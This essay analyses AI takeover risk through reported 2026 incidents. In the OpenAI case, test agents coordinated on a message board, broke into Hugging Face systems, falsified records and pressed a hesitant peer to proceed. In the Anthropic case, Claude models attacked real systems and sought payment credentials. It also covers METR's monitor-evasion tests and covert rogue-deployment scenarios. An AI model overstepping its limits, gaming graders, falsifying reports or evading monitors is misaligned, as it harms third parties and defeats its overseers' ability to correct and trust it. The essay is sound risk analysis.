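Another cause is that agents kept trying tasks that may have had no solution. The 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Wijk and colleagues cite an estimate by ExploitGym's creators that 30–40% of the target programs can't be broken into through the intended weakness. Agents that OpenAI allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to join the board.

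The remaining two causes involve how the agents interacted. OpenAI trains its models to share work through an official tool, and it believes they carried this habit into situations where they had no such tool and were supposed to work alone. Agents also adopted goals from their peers. One agent reasoned that it should not do unauthorised harm to real systems and paused. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as permission.

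Some agents read the board, called the activity unethical and left, but more than 90% of the 533 agents active at the height of the attack joined it. Wijk and colleagues report that the agents realised it was unethical and outside their task. The agents could recognise harm to a bystander and most still went ahead, which is what "too little" weight means in the premise of indifference.

These findings have serious limits. The three investigators had six days at OpenAI. The company chose the period, agreed to the seven questions they could examine, and could remove confidential information from their report. They could not run the research model, so they could not test whether changing one feature of the situation would change the agents' behaviour. There was far too much text for them to read themselves, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it, although copies of that model had taken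 part in the attack. They warn that its analysis often adopted the agents' viewpoint. At least 7% of the transcripts contained records that the agents had falsified, though all the cases the investigators found were small and obvious tests.

The investigation's scope did not include how the models came to behave this way, so the account of the causes in training comes from OpenAI. One experiment supports the view that circumstances mattered a great deal. When OpenAI later ran similar tests with the instructions and software that its customers' models have, the tendency to break into outside infrastructure fell, in the largest drop by a factor of more than 100.

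### Does the incident show instrumental convergence?

Most of the argument is about agents that stopped working on their own tasks. OpenAI reports that some of them began to collect access, credentials and information that might be generally useful to the group. This sounds like the behaviour Omohundro and Bostrom predicted, and several writers have interpreted it that way.

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) describes swarms of agents that cooperated to cheat, acquire resources and investigate their own mortality. Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* describes what it calls a perfect example of an AI pursuing success in ways nobody intended. The essay argues that training agents to succeed at tasks gives them goals at several levels: to succeed at the present task, to repeat the kinds of action that worked before, and to gain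 abilities that make them more successful in general. The economist Gans had doubted the paperclip scenario and argued for waiting until there was evidence of harm, but in *It's worse* (2026), Gans now thinks that evidence has arrived.

Arepo, who rejects the whole concept of instrumental convergence, criticises its use to explain this attack. The criticism has some merit, because the thesis is about agents with very different final goals. Nearly all the agents on the message board wanted to pass the same grader, so it isn't surprising that they wanted the same means.

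*Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives* (Higgins, 2026) argues that the dramatic accounts credit the models with too much. It says that OpenAI had failed to restrict the agents properly, and that they followed a logical path to an outside server instead of "cheating" or "hacking". Weak restrictions explain how the agents were able to leave, but not why they kept looking for ways out. The word "cheating" also seems fair for agents that wrote at length about how to deceive a grader.

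Justin Cappos, a professor at NYU, says in the university's *What Went Wrong* that AI models will pursue an assigned goal by any available means unless their training teaches them otherwise. He presents this as an engineering fact, but it is very close to what the theorists have been saying, and much of the disagreement is about tone.

A more substantial alternative explanation is that the agents were doing what they had learned in training. Breunig (2026), in *Who Taught the Models to Do That?*, complains that press coverage exaggerates the models' independence and hides the role of the people who built them. AI companies have spent years making agents more persistent and better at working together, and Breunig quotes an OpenAI job advertisement that describes the company's models as "persistent, proactive intelligence". On this view, the developers chose the traits that caused the trouble,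 so explaining it doesn't require a theory about all possible goals.

Agents that sought access to help them pass should have done so only while it could help, whereas agents acting from habit should have kept seeking it even when it couldn't. The same distinction applies to self-preservation.

Some of the evidence supports the first prediction. The agents on the board came overwhelmingly from tasks that no model had solved. Greenblatt, the third investigator, lists the agents' stated reasons in a summary of the full report (Greenblatt, 2026). The most common was to learn how the grader worked, and others included obtaining shared infrastructure or credentials. Activity directed at Hugging Face also dropped after the search turned up nothing useful about the grader, but it would have dropped anyway because many of the agents had finished their runs by then.

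Other evidence fits the second prediction better. Some agents ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chances of passing, because the results would help the rest. Agents acting as recruiters looked for others with little budget left and pressed them to volunteer. They argued that an agent which had already seen a flag by cheating could no longer score, so it had nothing to lose. But an agent that cared only about its own score would still have no reason to volunteer. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents were generally inclined to help their peers, much like the models that protected a fellow model from shutdown in Potter's experiments.

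Spending days trying to fool a nonexistent check also resembles the skilled but misjudged hacking that Taylor warns about. Taylor thinks this danger is a reason to focus more on limiting the actions a model can take.

Both explanations are probably partly right. The agents treated access as a means to an end, as the mild form of the thesis predicts, but the end was a good grade, and their unusual readiness to cooperate came from training. The published findings don't show agents accumulating resources without limit or keeping them for their own sake. Training explains where the traits came from, but it doesn't make the instrumental reading wrong, because an agent trained to persist will still look for whatever helps it finish.

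### Anthropic's four incidents

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real systems. Like OpenAI's models, they were taking hacking tests without the usual safeguards. Each test gave the model a fictional story, a target machine and a flag to find. The models were told in their prompts that they had no internet access, but the test environments, built by an outside partner, were connected to the internet by mistake.

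| Model | Harm to outsiders | What the model made of its surroundings |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Harmful software reached 15 systems, and the model entered a security company's database | Repeatedly stated that it was in a simulation |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | The model copied a company's user data in bulk and deleted records | Knew the company was real, but assumed it was part of the exercise |
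| An internal research model | The model broke into unrelated parties' accounts | Decided it was in a copy of the internet, then realised it wasn't and stopped |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | The model broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task | Not yet studied in the same depth |

In July, Anthropic first described these incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had believed their targets were simulated. It has since withdrawn that explanation because it thinks it gave too much credit to what Claude wrote about its own beliefs. It now blames the models for biased reasoning, meaning they interpreted the evidence in whatever way justified continuing, and for recklessness, meaning they were willing to keep working on the task even when this could cause harm.

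The evidence for biased reasoning comes mostly from experiments on the Mythos 5 transcript. The researchers restarted the model at various points and changed what it could see. Clearer signs that the systems were real made it more likely to mention possible harm, but hardly changed what it did. It stopped only when the proof was unmistakable. Fresh copies of Mythos 5 that saw individual results from the incident, without the preceding context, were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real.

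The other two models that Anthropic studied closely were only slightly less alarming. Opus 4.7 attacked far less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. The research model had stopped on its own, but it continued in most reruns, so it may have stopped only by chance.

Biased reasoning can lead an AI to harm people even if it has some concern for them. A model that would stop if it knew its victims were real can still harm them if it avoids reaching that conclusion while it has a task to finish. The same bias can also defeat oversight. One of Anthropic's new monitoring systems, which reads what models write as they reason, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's reasoning that the environment was simulated.

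Mythos 5 also provides a clearer example of resource-seeking than the mining at Alibaba. At one stage, its plan required a phone number, which cost money. It tried to use credentials for payment services and looked for cryptocurrency to pay for the number. When that failed, it found a free workaround and stopped looking for money.

Anthropic found no goal beyond the assigned task in any of the incidents, no cooperation between agents and no attempt to hide what had happened. This rules out some frightening possibilities, such as a secret plan, but it does not count against the argument about harmless goals, because the machine in the paperclip story has no hidden goal either. It lacks a sufficient reason to stop, as these models did on several occasions.

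The company could not find a single root cause. Some transcripts from reinforcement learning contained biased reasoning, but it did not become more frequent during training, which suggests that the training tasks did not directly reward it. More training on good behaviour reduced it. In a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Both newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that they were in a simulation, so it isn't clear how concerning the 30% rate is or how far the improvement would carry over to real systems.

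Here too, the main evidence comes from the company whose models caused the damage. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incident as bad, but it used its own model, Claude, to review the 9.2 million that looked suspicious. It has agreed to let METR investigate independently, with access to its staff and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents.

Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody tells Claude to carry out a cyberattack and further safeguards apply. The hacking tests probably made attacks seem normal to the models. But the three copies of Claude on the shared server only had to rewrite a program, and they still attacked whatever blocked their work.

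## What separates the damage seen so far from the end of humanity?

To wipe out humanity while pursuing a harmless goal, an AI system would need a goal that outlasts one task, the ability to plan over months, control of the physical production it depends on, and a way to defeat every attempt to stop it. As of late 2026, AI agents are closest to meeting the planning requirement and furthest from being able to run mines, power plants and factories. The evidence on whether agents have lasting goals and whether people can stop them is mixed, and some of the best evidence predates the July attack on Hugging Face.

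### Power or a good score?

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises the Frontier Risk Report that METR published in May. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to private information about how they use them. When agents faced hard tasks, they routinely deceived people or exceeded their authority to finish the task or appear to have finished it. Some of these actions were egregious, but outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious action to gain long-term power. It mostly found reward hacking and overreach in the service of the task.

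METR drew on public reports, incidents that companies disclosed to it privately, and cheating in its own tests. It gave little weight to staged scenarios like the blackmail story, so its conclusion doesn't depend on how those scenarios were written. But because the conclusion relies on what the companies noticed, an agent that was working towards power and hid it well would not have appeared among these incidents.

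METR also thought it plausible that agents were already capable of setting up a very small "rogue deployment", in which AI agents run without people knowing about it or allowing it, and that they had a motive for doing so. An agent could have that motive without wanting long-term power, for instance if extra copies would help it finish a job. Two months later, about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents came close to being a rogue deployment. OpenAI had started them, but it had not allowed them to work together.

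Those agents were working toward a good grade, and a goal of that kind would normally end with the test. But Cotra, one of the outside investigators, points out that some of their projects outlasted any single agent's run. When one agent finished, others continued from the messages it had left. A goal can therefore persist after a task ends, even if no individual model retains it.

Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes how a more ambitious goal could spread in the same way. An AI that seeks something like reward or deployment might form an ambitious goal by chance, or because somebody gave it an unusually ambitious task. This might have to happen only once if AIs then passed the goal on through shared context or persistent memory. Redwood Research adds that AIs that seek reward or deployment often take little to satisfy, which would make it easy for another AI, or a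 person, to recruit them for a bid for power. The agents in July did adopt goals from their peers, but only small ones, such as finding out how a grader worked.

### Planning over months

METR found that AI agents can already complete some software projects that would take a human expert weeks, when progress is easy to check. One example is recreating a complex program without seeing its source code. The agents did much worse on problems that required strategic judgement, stealth or anticipating an opponent's actions. A takeover would depend heavily on those skills, because people would change their defences in response and the AI would have no automatic test of whether its plan was working.

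Completing a task that takes a person weeks is also different from carrying out a plan that runs for weeks, because an agent may finish the task in far less time and nobody is trying to stop it. The messages investigators studied after the Hugging Face attack covered less than a week.

The gap is closing, though it is hard to tell how fast. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the abilities that matter for AI research are improving quickly and getting harder to measure. A test that has become too easy for the best models can't show when they become able to plan over months. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the company's models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed an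 early warning threshold.

AI systems that could do AI research on their own would leave people less time to notice such a change. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo (2026) put the chance of such systems existing by the end of 2028 at about 50%. Kokotajlo used to work on forecasting at OpenAI and now leads the AI Futures Project, a small research group. In November, the group moved the forecast earlier in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. It now expects AI that can replace the best human AI researchers in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown.

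### Machines that still need people

The incidents damaged software, data and accounts. None of them gave an AI system control of a factory, a mine or a power plant. When Claude Mythos 5 needed a phone number for its plan, it could not find a way to pay for one. A system that had to replace its own chips and generate its own electricity would face a far larger problem.

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) considers how an AI might get the industrial infrastructure and labor it needs. Automated factories, vehicles and power grids would be much easier for an AI to take over than ones that need human workers, so the danger grows as industry becomes more automated. Where machines still need people, an AI could pay, deceive or threaten them. But a new chip factory costs billions of dollars, and a project of that size is hard to hide. Carlsmith stresses that gaining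 power is difficult even for very capable systems that seek it.

An AI might not need to take anything over if people kept running the economy for it. In a scenario Cotra describes, agents set up a hidden deployment inside an AI company and tamper with the systems meant to detect it. The company keeps supplying computing power and building more capable models, which join the group and conceal it better. The agents gradually gain control of the company as it hands over more of its work, and by then governments and armies may depend on its models too. In this scenario, the lack of robots protects people much less than it seems to, because the agents take over industry last.

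Weapons are another exception, because an AI wouldn't need to run an economy to use them. Carlsmith notes that it could threaten or kill people with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. If it killed everyone while it still needed people to keep the power on, it would soon stop working too. A system that planned carefully would therefore wait, but one that planned badly might kill everyone anyway.

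### Could people still stop them?

In early 2026, METR concluded that AI agents at the four companies it examined could not have hidden a large rogue deployment from an active investigation, or kept one going if the company had made shutting it down a high priority. But it expected rogue deployments that are harder to shut down to become substantially more plausible within months.

To test Anthropic's defences, a METR researcher spent several weeks inside the company playing the part of a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. But nobody was monitoring the researcher's notes, and a monitor that read them would have caught the researcher almost immediately. The most advanced models had to write out equivalent notes to solve hard problems, so METR thought defeating the monitors would be very hard for the models of the time.

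Kokotajlo expects this advantage to disappear. Models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, so good behaviour in a test will soon be almost no evidence of how they behave elsewhere. Their written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to what they are doing, and their hacking skills could let them erase the traces. This is compatible with METR's finding, which describes models from the spring, because Kokotajlo's claim is partly a forecast. The July attack gives the forecast some support, because agents falsified records of their own actions, though crudely and to fool a grader rather than an investigator.

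Cotra thought in August that leading agents would probably be able to establish a lasting covert deployment within six months. That would be the first step of the route described above, and people could still intervene at later steps if someone was looking for problems. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* proposes that developers let METR study their internal incidents, including whether training may be suppressing evidence of worse problems. At present, companies decide how much outsiders see. Kokotajlo complained to the Senate that OpenAI let METR investigate only one of several incidents.

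Stopping a particular system is also easier than stopping its successors. Carlsmith thinks serious failures could lead to recalls, new laws or even worldwide bans, much as nuclear accidents led countries such as the United States to build fewer reactors. But climate change shows clear warnings aren't always enough. If safer AI costs more or works less well, cautious companies will fall behind careless ones unless something makes them all slow down.

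### A chain of six premises

Carlsmith also offered a way to combine these questions into one estimate. His argument concerns AI systems that make plans, understand how gaining power over people would affect those plans, and outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science, hacking or military strategy. It has six premises about what will happen by 2070, and he gives each one a probability that assumes the earlier ones are true.

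| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build ones that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some of them seek power in ways that do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
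| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe, one that destroys most of humanity's long-term potential | 95% | 5.1% |

These figures are now mostly out of date. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate from about 5% to more than 10%, and the first two premises now look largely settled. Systems that plan and understand their situation exist, companies are competing to build better ones, and Kokotajlo told the Senate that AIs are rapidly becoming superhuman at hacking. Treating those two premises as certain and leaving the other probabilities unchanged would give 9.9%. That calculation is still too simple, because the other probabilities assumed that the world might have decades to prepare.

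Carlsmith's damage premise sets the threshold at $1 trillion, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. The incidents of 2026, which involved intrusions into dozens of servers, came nowhere near that. Even a trillion dollars of damage would be far less severe than the loss of all human power.

Estimating a risk by multiplying the probabilities of many premises can make it look smaller than it is. People hesitate to call any single premise nearly certain, so each extra one lowers the result. Somebody who never goes above 80% can't get more than about 26% from six premises or 7% from twelve. People may also forget to judge each premise as if the earlier ones had already come true. If AI systems had already done a trillion dollars of damage, that would be strong evidence that people were failing to control them, and the next premise would deserve a higher probability than it seems to deserve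 today. A catastrophe could also happen even if one of the premises were false. For example, a company might build such a system out of curiosity, without any strong incentive.

The estimate could also be too high. Carlsmith says he generally suspects that detailed visions of the future usually turn out wrong, and that most people he discusses the subject with are already worried about it. Using fewer steps isn't clearly better, because it can hide things that all have to happen. A version with three premises also came to about 5%, but by then he was used to thinking in terms of six. When he tried low and high values for each premise, the answer ranged from about 1% to about 40%. The chain is therefore more useful for showing where two people disagree than for producing a number they should both accept.

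Thorstad disputes the power-seeking premises because he thinks no leading defence of instrumental convergence is strong enough to support them. He could accept all the argument's premises about incentives and still put the overall probability of catastrophe very low.

### Present estimates, and what they measure

An existential catastrophe need not kill anyone, because people could lose control of their future and live on. Carlsmith's original chain of estimates gives a 5.4% chance of permanent disempowerment. If Greenblatt is right that a complete takeover has about a 25% chance of killing everyone, the chance of extinction is about 1.4%.

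More recent warnings are about extinction itself. *AI insiders fear extinction. Security experts see a familiar fight* (Hall) reports that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused the company, and OpenAI before it, of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who still leads alignment research at Anthropic, agreed and put the chance that AI kills all humans within ten years at more than 10%. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) quotes Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most cited scientists in the field, as calling 10% within 20 years a reasonable number to give governments. In 2024 Hinton also said he actually thought the existential threat was above 50%.

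| Source of the estimate | Outcome | Period | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, 2021 | Existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI | By 2070 | About 5% |
| Carlsmith, 2022 | The same | By 2070 | More than 10% |
| Hinton | AI wipes out humanity | 20 years | 10% |
| Hubinger, 2026 | AI kills all humans | 10 years | More than 10% |

Hubinger's figure and Carlsmith's 2022 figure are both "more than 10%", but Hubinger's is much more pessimistic because it covers a worse outcome in a much shorter time. Combined with Greenblatt's 25%, it would imply at least a 40% chance of a complete takeover within a decade, unless Hubinger thinks a takeover would be deadlier than Greenblatt does. Bensinger and colleagues, who write for MIRI, go further and expect extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with anything like current methods. Their claim is conditional, so it can't go in the table beside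 the others. None of these numbers comes from a model tested against events, and they are best read as statements of how worried each person is.

Computer security specialists tend to describe the same incidents differently. Artem Dinaburg of the security company Trail of Bits told Hall that they have generally been security incidents. If agents are accessing systems they shouldn't, better security may be the most attainable place to start. Dinaburg doesn't predict that this will be enough, and says that alignment looks much harder than his own work. Nidhi Aggarwal of HackerOne, another security company, is less reassuring, saying that existing defences were developed against human attackers, who have to sleep, and that a motivated group of 10,000 cooperating agents will eventually find a way in.

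Cotra sees the Hugging Face attack as a major warning, and perhaps the last clear one. She thinks it was more than halfway from the reward hacks of six months earlier, in which single agents edited tests or looked up answers, to a full takeover. She points to the number of agents, their cooperation, the length and ambition of their projects, and their attempts to falsify records. The agents did not try hard to hide from people, but she thinks they easily could have. A later group might do so, and a company might fix the visible symptoms without removing the cause.

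"More than half" is hard to defend as a measurement, because nobody knows how long the remaining distance is. It fits the agents' behaviour, which changed remarkably quickly, but not their control of power plants or armies, where they had made no visible progress. The security experts are right that stronger barriers would have prevented these particular attacks, and this matters because most agents still have to get through barriers that people control. Cotra worries about what will happen once companies rely on AI systems to build and watch those barriers. The two views lead to different forecasts but support some of the same precautions.

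### Bids for power that can't succeed

Most takeover scenarios assume that the AI knows what it is doing. *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking*, another essay by Carlsmith, counts an action as a takeover attempt only if it is rational for the AI and has a realistic chance of success by a reasonably accurate estimate. On that assumption, people are fairly safe until an AI could plausibly take over.

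Taylor drops the assumption, since a model that seeks power out of habit, or because it is playing a character, may be much better at hacking than at judging whether a hack serves a wider plan. Such a model could carry out each dangerous step competently as part of a scheme that could never work. METR found similarly uneven abilities in its tests, where agents did best when success was easy to check.

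The disease machine shows why this weakens deterrence. It was better off staying honest as long as breaking into other laboratories carried a 2% risk of ending the project. Suppose the risk is really 50%, but the machine puts it at 0.1%. It attacks because it expects a 99.9% chance of a cure from the break-in, when the real chance is about 50%. Stronger defences don't discourage a machine that can't tell how strong they are. They only make the attack more likely to fail, and it may badly damage people's systems whether or not it succeeds.

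Doomed attempts by AI to take power may come before any that could succeed, but they are less likely to cause extinction because people would usually survive to stop them. Weapons are the main exception, because a disease could keep spreading and kill nearly everyone even after the AI that released it had failed.

Taylor proposes limiting what a model can do, which is close to what the security experts recommend. These limits would also help against a system that planned well, at least until it found a way around them. A failed takeover attempt would be hard to overlook, so it might provoke the kind of response that followed nuclear accidents, but the hidden deployment Cotra describes would give people no such warning.
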